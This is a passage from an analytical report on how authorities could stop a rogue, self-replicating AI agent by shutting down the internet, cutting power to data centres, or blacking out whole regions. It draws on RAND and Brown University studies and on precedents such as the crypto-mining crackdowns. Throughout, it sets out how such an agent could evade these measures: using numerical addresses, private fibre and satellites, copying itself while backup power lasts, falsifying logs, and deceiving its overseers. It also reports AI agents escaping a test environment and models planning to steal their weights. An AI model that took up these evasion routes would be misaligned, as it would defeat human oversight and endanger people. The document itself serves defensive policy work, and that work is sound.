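The United States would also need to control nearly all the Tier 1 networks at once, and Vermeer thinks most of them are probably based abroad. No official list of these networks exists, but their customer numbers give a good idea of which ones matter. Controlling the American ones might isolate the United States from everyone else. Even then, monitoring systems at other networks would detect such a large change and might automatically filter or reverse it.

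A more secure version of BGP could make a shutdown easier, because it checks route announcements against certificates that trace back to five regional registries. But few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of companies interested in routing security, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

Finally, the plan assumes that the AI can't build its own fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer doubts this assumption for a highly capable system that already controls many machines. The assumption is much safer for an agent on one rented server, which doesn't control its hosting company's routers and loses its connection when they do.

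### Disabling the name system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that routers use. When someone opens a website, a server called a resolver, often run by their internet provider, looks up the address. It first queries a root server to find the servers that handle names ending in ".com", then queries one of those to find the server that handles the site, and finally queries that server for the address. The resolver saves each answer for a set time.

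Twelve organisations run the internet's 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are headquartered in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers the root servers possibly the most tractable way to hinder internet traffic, because they have so few operators, all in the United States or friendly countries.

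Disabling the root servers would have little effect at first, because resolvers would keep using their saved answers. After about a day, most lookups would fail. Administrators who had kept a copy of the root file, which is small, could use it to keep lookups working for longer. People could still reach any site whose numerical address they knew.

Sending a 1 TB AI model takes 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second. If every copy did nothing but send the model to another suitable machine, one copy could become about a thousand within a day. In practice, a shortage of suitable machines would probably slow the spread much sooner, but losing the domain name system would not.

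The plan's weakest assumption is that the AI needs domain names. Vermeer warns that a "clever" AI could use numerical addresses instead, but it wouldn't need to be especially clever. Any agent that can use a command line can save the addresses of its other copies in a file beforehand. It would have more trouble with services it doesn't control, such as marketplaces and payment sites, whose addresses change and whose human customers also find them by name. Disabling the name system would therefore damage an agent's business more than its coordination, and it would do the same damage to every other online business.

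### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Both of those methods leave the physical lines intact, so a capable AI might find another way to use them. Disconnecting the lines would be more reliable, but there are far too many. Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,000 internet exchange points, where networks meet, and another of more than 1,500. There were also more than 600 submarine cables in service or planned in early 2025. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government. Vermeer considers it physically impossible in any useful amount of time.

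A few exchange points, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Vermeer concludes that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic.

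Disrupted traffic doesn't necessarily stop. Routers look for another path, and whatever still fits goes through the remaining lines. Even if someone disabled every exchange point, Vermeer expects that traffic would probably slow down rather than halt. How much this matters depends on what an AI agent has to send:

| What the agent sends | 1 gigabit/s | 100 megabits/s | 1 megabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
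| A 1 TB model | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| A 20 GB model | Under 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| A 10 KB message | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |

Slowing the internet a thousandfold would almost stop the largest models from spreading, but existing copies could still exchange messages as before. It would also do little to stop an agent that runs on public weights if a copy is already available nearby.

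Governments could make disconnection faster by preparing for it. In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) suggests mechanical breakers, not themselves connected to the internet, that would automatically cut power to it in an emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure on this scale because a false alarm would have such severe consequences.

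### Satellites and private fibre

Submarine cables reportedly carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, so cutting all of them would greatly reduce capacity. But one satellite connection at 100 megabits a second could still send a 1 TB model to another continent in a day, and coordination needs far less bandwidth.

Satellite links matter most to an AI that has human helpers. A rented server normally reaches the internet through the data centre's fibre, so an agent on it would need someone to install a satellite terminal and connect the server to it. In Iran, people set up terminals for themselves and their neighbours. A worldwide shutdown would also have to include the satellite operators. The United States could order SpaceX to turn off Starlink, but it has no such authority over operators in other countries.

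Private fibre is harder to shut down. Large content companies connect their networks directly to one another and own long-distance lines, including some submarine cables, so much of their traffic never passes through a public exchange point. Vermeer notes that these connections would remain even if someone disabled every exchange point and submarine cable and shut down the satellite operators. Some of these companies, such as Google, also rent out servers, so an agent with servers at two Google sites could send data between them over Google's own lines. However, a private network is easier to close than the public internet in one respect, because a single company controls it.

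### Removing the AI without the internet

Even a successful shutdown would leave the copies of the AI on their host machines, and people would have to remove them without the internet. Industrial control systems, finance, public safety and the armed forces all depend on the internet to some extent, so the shutdown would cause a second crisis while responders were removing the copies.

Suppose the AI had infected a million computers and a technician needed half an hour to clean each one. Ten thousand technicians could do the work in about six working days, not counting travel. That might be manageable, but only if they already knew which computers to clean. Investigators usually find infected machines by watching their traffic or scanning the network, which a shutdown would largely prevent. A shutdown would also cut off the usual way of distributing a clean-up program, so technicians would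 have to carry it on portable drives.

Vermeer suggests using AI tools against a rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue system and delete it, while simpler programs called "digital vermin" would spread quickly and use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer would release these tools before shutting down the internet, which makes sense because they have to spread over it. Both ideas are speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to be effective, and people could then lose control of it too. However, it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

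For these reasons, Vermeer is pessimistic about a country acting alone at short notice. If countries planned before a crisis, each could carry out its own local or national measures without needing to seize control of foreign networks. Egypt's providers withdrew most of the country's routes within 20 minutes, so getting governments to agree would probably take longer than carrying out the shutdown.

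### Partial cuts against weaker agents

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed the RAND paper before publication, has since replied that a network shutdown doesn't have to be complete to disrupt a rogue AI, although the AI would probably continue to spread globally. Suppose, in a simple model, that there are 1,000 copies, that each makes an average of 0.2 new copies a day, and that defenders remove 10% of all copies a day. The number of copies grows by 10% a day and reaches about 17,000 after a month. If a partial shutdown reduces copying by 60%, the number shrinks by 2% a day, to about 550 after the same period.

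That assumes the defenders can work as fast as before. If the cut also halves their removal rate, the number of copies grows by 3% a day and reaches about 2,400. A partial cut therefore has to hinder the AI considerably more than it hinders the defenders.

How useful a cut is also depends on how capable the AI is and how far it has spread. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a highly capable system escapes, when it still depends on a few identifiable machines. Disconnecting those machines may be enough, but responders might have only hours. When a less capable system misbehaves on a few known servers, the hosting company can stop it. Colgan and colleagues expect authorities to want a power cut most when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware.

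A broad but incomplete network cut seems most useful against what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, meaning many copies of a fairly unsophisticated agent spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. There are too many copies to suspend one by one, and each is unlikely to find another route when one is cut. The cut would also separate copies from their tools and income, so those on rented servers would stop when their rental ran out.

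People disagree about whether such a swarm is close. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. Several security experts quoted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted this. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, which is also much of the reason nobody can easily shut it down. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said a swarm has "a clear leash" because, unlike an ordinary botnet, it needs AI models and a lot of computing power.

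In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun similarly said that very few places have the hardware to host the most capable models. If so, defenders could concentrate on those places and leave the rest of the internet alone. But Thickstun also said fears of a takeover would be more realistic if models could copy themselves to other systems, and by then there was already evidence that they could. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites UK government tests in which models' measured ability to do so rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although none tried it spontaneously. The hardware limit is also temporary, since models that run on a home computer reach any given level of capability only about nine months after the best models do.

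### Regional cuts and ordinary users

A regional cut can protect places the AI hasn't reached yet, but like a national shutdown, it doesn't stop copies on either side from working. It also needs more upkeep the longer it lasts, because networks keep forming new links. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compared monthly maps of the links between networks from September 2024 to September 2026. Keeping two halves of the internet apart for those two years would have meant blocking 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links as a single map showed. That seems manageable for governments that keep their maps up to date, but private links and satellite terminals may not appear on the maps.

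A worldwide shutdown would be a poor way to stop ordinary people from using AI. It wouldn't affect offline models, and the companies that run hosted models can already cut off their users without one. Slowing the internet would achieve even less, because even an old telephone modem could deliver a 500-token answer in a third of a second. A slowdown would mainly affect people who hadn't yet downloaded a model and didn't know anyone with a copy.

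## Cutting power to data centres

Cutting the power to a data centre is harder than it looks, because owners design data centres to keep running when the grid fails, and US law gives officials no quick way to disconnect one. Still, it involves a single site and usually a single utility, whereas a worldwide internet shutdown would need the cooperation of many companies and governments.

### Grid supply, batteries and generators

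Electricity normally reaches a large data centre through high-voltage lines and a substation, which lowers the voltage. If the supply fails or its voltage strays too far from normal, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries in a fraction of a second. Diesel generators then start up and take over. An engineer who designs such systems wrote in Power Magazine that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The generators also have to run the cooling, because the chips would overheat within minutes without it. Modern Power Systems describes the cooling as sensitive to voltage disturbances.

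The durations below are typical values, and sites vary a lot:

| Source | Takes over | Lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Almost instantly | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Diesel generators | Within about a minute | One to three days on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
| On-site gas plant | Already running | As long as gas arrives |

For generators, the arithmetic is

hours of backup ≈ litres of diesel ÷ (0.27 × load in kilowatts).

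A data centre drawing 100 megawatts (MW), about as much as 80,000 American homes, burns 27,000 litres of diesel an hour when it runs on backup generators. A two-day reserve is about 1.3 million litres, and once that is used up, the site needs almost one full road tanker every hour. Police could stop these deliveries far more easily than they could drain the site's tanks.

Some newer sites barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that will get most of their power on site, with about 10,600 MW of announced capacity. Disconnecting them from the grid would achieve little, but they still need fuel and permits. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for the fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2,500 MW campus for Oracle. The decision could delay the project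 by years.

### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

Backup power has already kept data centres running through two recent events that severed their grid connection, according to Colgan and colleagues, whose Brown University white paper of 28 October 2026 is the most detailed study of cutting power to a rogue AI. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, shows how well the backup works:

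| Date | Cause | Switched to backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Six brief faults | 1,500 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Voltage disturbance | 1,800 MW |
| Summer 2025 | Substation fire | Sites served by that substation |
| 22 July 2026 | Failure of one high-voltage line | About 3,800 MW |

None of the July 2024 faults lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that the data centres' own controls disconnected all of the lost load, not the utility's equipment. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that the data centres stayed off the grid for hours, partly because staff at many sites had to reconnect them by hand.

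The substation fire is the closest of the four to a deliberate cut, because the sites couldn't simply switch back to grid power. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environment department as saying that the sites ran on backup power for several days.

These events also show that disconnecting many sites at once can disturb the grid. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so a sudden drop in demand pushes voltage and frequency up. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compares the 2025 loss to a large nuclear plant coming online unexpectedly. In July 2026, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, according to PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states. The resulting voltage disturbance caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the total slightly lower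 and called it the largest load transfer PJM had experienced. 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

A grid that survived losing 3,800 MW of load without warning could easily handle the disconnection of a single 100 MW site. If an order covered every data centre in Northern Virginia, they would need to be disconnected in stages.

### Six steps from detection to disconnection

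Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a runaway system as a ladder. Responders would try the least disruptive step first and move down the list as each one failed:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the firm deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts nobody knows about |
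| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies, colocation operator | One route stays open, or the legal authority is unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

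The fourth and sixth steps both cut power, but in different places. Staff inside the building can open breakers between the generators and the computers, or switch off one customer's racks and leave the rest running. The utility can only cut the line outside, and the batteries and generators are there to keep the computers running when that line fails.

In the white paper's main scenario, an agent runs on leased servers and hides behind the billing account of the firm that owns it. It uses a closed frontier model that the developer licensed to the firm for private use. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, extracts money disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond.

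Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose this moderately dangerous system. Officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, but they would be much less likely to do so for an agent that is robbing companies, so ordinary law matters more in this case.

Cutting grid power matters only if the earlier steps fail. They could fail because the developer won't act, because it can't, because the agent has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures are not independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, all four would coincide only once in 10,000 cases. The argument seems right for a system actively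 resisting shutdown, but the operator can probably just turn off one that is merely malfunctioning.

### Why officials could not lawfully cut the power in time

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could legally cut its power quickly. Heatmap's *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, and that their drafters didn't expect something happening autonomously in one building to endanger people thousands of miles away.

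Some local building codes let officials disconnect a property's electricity to remove an immediate hazard to life, and utilities cut power around fires. But these emergency powers deal with dangers at the site, such as faulty wiring. An official who used them to stop software in the building from attacking a hospital in another state could expect a legal challenge.

If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is therefore a court order, which could compel the data centre operator to shut the facility down from inside so that generators could not keep it running. Colgan and colleagues consider cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They identify five ways a power shutdown order could fail, including difficulty in locating the agent, backup power, and uncertainty about which institutions may act. They argue that current policy proposals do little about these problems because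 the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system, not on how to carry out the decision. DW reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would have companies disable software processes rather than install a physical switch.

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to turn off data centres voluntarily because they earn revenue from them. It adds that when models planned to steal their own weights in tests, AI companies found reasons to dismiss each incident.

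### Cutting power to an agent that can move

The white paper covers only agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting power is unlikely to work on an agent that can move to other computers faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order. They add that some agents already seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device.

Backup power makes the timing worse. Cutting the grid supply stops such an agent only if

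detection time + time to get an order + backup time < time to move elsewhere.

If the generators run for two days after the utility cuts the power, and the network stays up, the agent could send out 21 copies of a 1 TB model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The agent would also learn from the cut that somebody was trying to stop it.

Responders would therefore do better to disconnect the site's network before cutting its power, or to send people to switch off the breakers inside the building, which leaves the servers no time on backup power. If the agent has already moved, cutting power to its old servers may still reduce its computing capacity, but it doesn't end the incident.

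### The case for electricity as a safety lever

Supporters of using energy systems for AI safety accept that controlling electricity is not a complete solution. They argue first that a large AI site is hard to hide. Someone can copy a model, smuggle chips or move money abroad, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts stays where it is. It needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and permits, so utilities and officials learn about it long before it opens.

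Supporters of power cutoffs also value them because they work outside the software. An AI that corrupts its own monitoring may defeat several digital safeguards at once, but a mechanical breaker doesn't rely on any of them. A rogue system would have to secure its electricity, cooling and maintenance before it could safely defy people. That preparation might take months and give people more chances to notice.

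Much of the proposed benefit would come from preparing before a crisis. A utility could require anyone requesting a very large connection to disclose who will use the computers, what other services share the site, and how long its generators can run. Regulators could then make the connection conditional on a tested shutdown procedure. These steps would answer several of the objections in the white paper, which covers only what officials could do under current law without such preparation.

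A case in New Jersey suggests that visibility alone does not ensure enforcement. DataOne was running one of the largest planned data centres on the East Coast on 62 generators the size of truck trailers, without permits. Anyone could have photographed the generators from the air, but they escaped enforcement until reporters did so. Simon (2026), in *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal*, reports that state regulators issued their largest fine ever against a data centre less than a month after journalists first exposed the generators, but let them run for another 45 days. This was a permit dispute, not an emergency, so the response to a rogue AI would presumably be faster.

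An AI agent can also run unnoticed inside a known data centre. A server with eight high-end AI chips can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, and it draws about 10 kW, one ten-thousandth of the load of a 100 MW data centre. The utility can't pick out that server from its meter readings, and cutting the site's power to stop the agent would shut down 10,000 times as much computing as necessary. Electricity is therefore a much better chokepoint for a huge training run or a whole site devoted to one system than for a single rented server.

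### Existing rules for cutting off large users

Utilities already cut large users' power when electricity is short. In June 2025, Texas enacted a law requiring regulators to set standards under which large users, including data centres, must be disconnected during grid emergencies, according to Particle News' *States and grid operators advance emergency cutoffs for AI data centers*. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that, from June 2027, PJM will cut off data centres of 50 MW or more during shortages. PJM will pay them and usually give 30 minutes to a few days' warning.

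Cryptocurrency mining offers older precedents for treating one kind of computing differently. The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec can order miners on its blockchain tariff to cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut miners off when its grid was under strain.

All of these rules exist to relieve the grid, and a data centre that switches to diesel relieves it just as well as one that shuts down. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres to make that switch during a heatwave so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The computers kept running, so to stop an AI system, the rules would also have to cover the generators and have a trigger other than an electricity shortage.

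In July 2026, federal energy regulators ordered NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, to issue requirements for large computing loads by the end of the year. The order responds to data centres disconnecting from the grid too abruptly, as they did in Virginia, but it may also help responders find the sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the order settled whether NERC has the authority to make data centres register. A register would give responders a list of sites to start from, though it would not show which AI models are at each one.

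### Circuit breakers that trip unless someone intervenes

Rosenfeld proposes mechanical breakers for data centres, internet providers and large network switches. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would cut the power unless the human operator at its site had acted within the previous three hours to prevent it. Stopping a system would not require a court order, because the power would go off if the operator did nothing. Rosenfeld also hopes that an AI that knew about the breakers would hesitate to harm the people it needed to keep the power on.

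One drawback is that a site would lose power whenever its operator forgot the deadline. With 10,000 sites and a one-in-a-thousand chance that an operator misses the deadline, about 10 sites would lose power by mistake every week. In a real emergency, people might have to wait up to a week for the next deadline. An agent that feeds its operators false logs, like the one in the white paper, would also keep running, because the operators would see no reason to let the power go off. Cutting the grid supply would start the generators, so the breaker would have to be between the generators and the computers.

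### Which copies a power cut would reach

Cutting power to data centres can stop open-weight models as well as closed ones if they run in a building that responders can identify. This includes open models that companies sell access to, and agents that run on rented servers whose host is known.

Cutting power becomes less useful as sites get smaller. A single server running a trillion-parameter model draws about as much electricity as a few electric ovens, so a company could keep it in an ordinary office without asking the utility for a special connection. US officials have no authority over a copy of the model abroad.

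Cutting power to data centres would not stop models running on home computers. These models have no data centre operator for officials to order to shut down, and their power use doesn't reveal which homes are running them. Officials could therefore stop these copies only by cutting power to everyone in the area.

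## Cutting power to whole regions

Utilities can cut power to homes and offices from a control room. They can switch off a neighbourhood's line, which they do when electricity runs short, or disconnect a single customer through a smart meter, usually over an unpaid bill.

### Load shedding and remote disconnection

Electricity leaves a local substation on medium-voltage lines called feeders. One feeder might carry about 5 MW to 2,000 homes and businesses. When demand exceeds supply, the grid operator tells each local utility how many megawatts to shed, and the utility opens the breakers on enough feeders to reach that number. If the shortage lasts, the utility normally rotates the outage, restoring one group of feeders after an hour or so and cutting another. Substation relays can also open breakers automatically if the grid's frequency falls too far.

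Opening a feeder's breaker cuts power to everyone on the line. Suppose a feeder serves 2,000 customers, and one in 100 is running a model that officials want to stop. Opening the breaker would cut power to those 20 customers and 1,980 others. If the only target were a 60-watt laptop, the utility would have to shed over 80,000 times the laptop's load. Utilities also try to spare feeders that supply hospitals, water plants and emergency services, which keeps the power on for any homes on those feeders that are running a model.

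Utilities can cut power more precisely through smart meters, many of which contain a switch that can be opened remotely to disconnect a single address. This cuts off everything behind the meter, including lighting, refrigeration, often heating, and any medical equipment. In an office or apartment block with a single meter, that could affect hundreds of people. Meters for large business customers often have no built-in switch, so someone has to go to the site to disconnect them. Some meters can limit a customer's power instead of cutting it off, but a limit high enough to run a refrigerator would also let the customer run a laptop.

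Some smart meters receive messages over mobile networks, so a utility might be unable to reach them if officials had already cut the network. The larger problem is that the utility needs to know which addresses to disconnect.

### How governments found cryptocurrency miners

Crackdowns on cryptocurrency mining are the closest precedent for finding and cutting off scattered computers. Miners run computers around the clock to make enormous numbers of guesses, and whoever first finds a valid one earns new coins. Researchers could measure the crackdowns' effect because the worldwide rate of guessing, called the hash rate, roughly tracks how much mining equipment is running.

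China had the most miners and made the largest attempt to remove them. In June 2021, the province of Sichuan ordered the local branch of the state utility to shut down 26 suspected mining companies by Sunday, according to a notice that the South China Morning Post verified. Electricity suppliers also had to investigate their other customers, cut off any miners immediately and report back within days. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) adds that the notice told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" to find other miners.

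Large mines were easy to find because they used so much electricity. To find smaller ones, officials combined electricity data with internet records. Most miners connect to a mining pool, a service that combines many people's computing power and divides the earnings. The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021) explains that the authorities knew the big pools' internet addresses, so state-owned internet providers could look up which customers were connecting to them. Some people mining at home received a call from their provider and then an inspection.

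Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses this way. Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.01% of the province's demand, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021). That is an average of 2.4 kW per address, about as much as a large electric heater uses. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions, including government agencies and universities, so the state was unknowingly supplying power to some of the miners.

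Other governments relied more on electricity use and on people to find miners. In 2025, Kuwait raided an area where miners had taken over around 100 homes, some of which used up to 20 times the normal amount of power. The area's consumption fell by 55% after the raids, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). DW reported that Malaysia's national utility had detected 13,827 illegal mining sites by 2025, after losing over $1 billion to electricity theft in less than six years.

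Iran banned cryptocurrency mining from late May to 22 September 2021 to reduce blackouts. About 85% of its mining was unlicensed, and Fortune (2021) reported that the government used spies to look for machines hidden in places such as homes and mosques. Naharnet (2024) reported that three years later, miners were renting empty apartments and spreading their machines among them, and the state electricity company was offering $725 to anyone who reported an unlicensed site.

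### How much mining stopped and how much came back

China's crackdown worked very quickly at first. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reported that the worldwide hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021. This roughly matched China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that nearly all Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. The table shows what happened to China's reported share:

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
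|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| Just before the crackdown | About 38% |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% |

By September 2021, China's share had recovered to more than half its spring level. The figures up to 2022 come from the University of Cambridge, which relied on mining pools to report where their users were. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) calls it unlikely that so much equipment restarted within a single month. It suggests that many miners had already resumed during the summer, using foreign relay servers to hide their location, and later grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. If so, the reported share of zero for July and August was too low, although the drop in the worldwide hash rate shows that the June shutdown was real.

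*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) has the newest figure, which ranks China third in the world by hashrate five years after the ban. It comes from a mining company's data, so it isn't strictly comparable with earlier figures. The ban has had a lasting effect on China's share but has not come close to ending mining there.

Whether a miner survived depended a lot on size. The biggest companies shipped their machines abroad. Medium-sized ones did worst, because their electricity use was easy to spot and the price of used equipment had collapsed. Small operators could hide. CNBC interviewed a miner it called Ben, who had spread 1,000 machines around the country wherever friends let him plug some in. Another 5,000 ran on small, off-grid hydroelectric plants in Sichuan. When officials asked one power plant about suspicious activity, its owner covered for him. Ben switched off for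 a few days, disguised his network traffic better and started again.

The machines that left China kept working elsewhere, and by the end of 2021 the worldwide hash rate was almost back to its level before the ban. Moving an AI model only requires copying a file to a computer that can run it, without shipping and installing heavy equipment as miners had to. A regional crackdown on local models could therefore reduce use in that region but have no lasting effect on total use worldwide.

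Many miners went to Kazakhstan, which soon ran short of electricity. In January 2022, the national grid operator cancelled all planned supply to miners for the last week of the month, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* reports that officials stopped 34 illegal sites over three days in February. The sites had a combined load of 202 MW, an average of about 6 MW each, which is more than a feeder might carry. In March, CoinDesk reported that 106 more mines had stopped, 55 of them voluntarily.

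Losing the internet had stopped miners even faster. On 5 January 2022, during violent protests, Kazakhstan's largest telecommunications company shut down its internet service. Within hours, Bitcoin's worldwide computing power had fallen by 12%, according to figures that Fortune (2022) cited. The machines still had electricity, but miners earn nothing if they can't communicate with the Bitcoin network, whereas a language model can run offline.

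Iran's mining seems to have fallen most when the grid was disrupted. Philpot estimates that after the air strikes of February 2026, the country's hash rate dropped from about 9 to 2 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second, and attributes the drop to damaged infrastructure and emergency load shedding. The internet blackout that began at the same time probably contributed, and may also have hidden some machines that were still running.

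### Why a laptop is harder to find than a mine

A miner has to run machines almost constantly to make a profit, which produces a high, steady load. Most people use a language model for short periods. The table compares the extra electricity with the 30 kilowatt-hours a day that a typical American home uses:

| Equipment | Extra use per day | Increase for the home |
|---|---|---|
| Average mining address in Jiangsu | 58 kWh | 193% |
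| Gaming desktop, running a model nonstop | 10.8 kWh | 36% |
| Gaming desktop, two hours a day | 0.9 kWh | 3% |
| Laptop, running a model nonstop | 1.4 kWh | 5% |
| Laptop, two hours a day | 0.12 kWh | 0.4% |

A 1 MW mine, which Ben said now counts as sizable in China, uses as much electricity as 800 homes. The laptop adds less to electricity use than the normal difference between a warm day and a cold one. A desktop that runs an agent day and night might show up as a constant extra 450 watts, but so would a dehumidifier or a heated aquarium, and an inspector would find many of those for every AI agent.

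The Chinese method of combining electricity data with internet records would also fail against an offline model, because the model doesn't connect to anything like a mining pool. The nearest equivalent would be a record of who had downloaded weights from sites such as Hugging Face. That list could be long, but it would miss everyone who got the files on a USB stick, and it wouldn't show who was currently running the model. Peer-to-peer inference would be easier to trace, since its computers have to keep exchanging data.

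Physical searches would also be harder, because neighbours notice loud, hot mining machines, while a laptop running a model looks like any other laptop. Cutting off individual customers worked against much of the mining industry because miners left evidence of their location. Without that evidence, the remaining option is to cut off everyone in a region, and two recent blackouts suggest what the effects would be.

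### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment in Texas while demand for heating rose sharply. Early on 15 February, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to start cutting power to customers, known as load shedding, to prevent a complete collapse of the grid. ERCOT later said the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse. At the worst point, utilities were shedding 20,000 MW. Federal regulators called it the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history.

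More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The utilities meant to rotate the outages, but they had to shed so much load that almost the only feeders still on were those supplying hospitals and other critical sites. Many of the same homes therefore stayed without power for days. In a University of Houston survey, 69% of respondents had lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half had lost running water. Some utilities also cut power to gas facilities that fuelled power plants, because nobody had registered those facilities as critical, and this made the electricity shortage worse.

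The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. Exposure to cold caused 161 of them, and 19 were from carbon monoxide poisoning as people used cars, grills and generators to stay warm. Some of the others, such as 22 deaths in traffic accidents, may have had little to do with the power cuts. But BuzzFeed News estimated a toll of about 700 by analyzing how many more people died than usual.

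Phone and internet service failed mainly where local equipment lost power and its batteries or generators ran out. Places that kept their electricity often stayed online.

This load shedding would have been a deadly and incomplete way to stop computers. The 20,000 MW was about a quarter of what Texans would otherwise have been using. If the cut had reached a quarter of the computers running local models, and 30% of their users had found another source of power, it would have halted about 18% of use (0.25 × 0.7). A government that wanted to stop more would have to cut off the feeders that utilities try hardest to protect.

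### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was an accident that cut power to more than 50 million people, nearly everyone in mainland Spain and Portugal. At 12:33 Spanish time, after a rapid rise in voltage, power plants disconnected one after another and both mainland grids collapsed within seconds. Operators restored Portugal's high-voltage network by shortly after midnight and Spain's by about four in the morning, although some customers waited a little longer.

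News reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout. Three members of a family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator at their home. Other deaths involved a fire started by a candle and the failure of home breathing equipment. The toll was far lower than in Texas, probably because the power was back within a day and the weather was mild. A deliberate cut to stop a rogue AI might have to last much longer and might come during harsher weather.

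Internet use fell in two stages. Cloudflare measured an immediate drop in traffic of about half in Portugal and 60% in Spain compared with the week before, as one would expect when home routers and desktop computers lose power. Over the next five hours, traffic fell further, to about 90% below normal in Portugal and 80% below in Spain. Many phone masts have only a few hours of battery power, so people who had switched to their phones gradually lost their connections too.

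These figures suggest that a regional power cut would stop hosted AI more effectively than offline AI. Within an afternoon, most people in Portugal could not have reached a chatbot in a data centre abroad, even if both the data centre and their phone were working. Someone with a model on a charged laptop could have kept using it all day. Officials would consider a regional power cut mainly because a network cut can't stop offline models, but for the first few hours the power cut would affect laptop users much as a network cut would.

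### Batteries and generators

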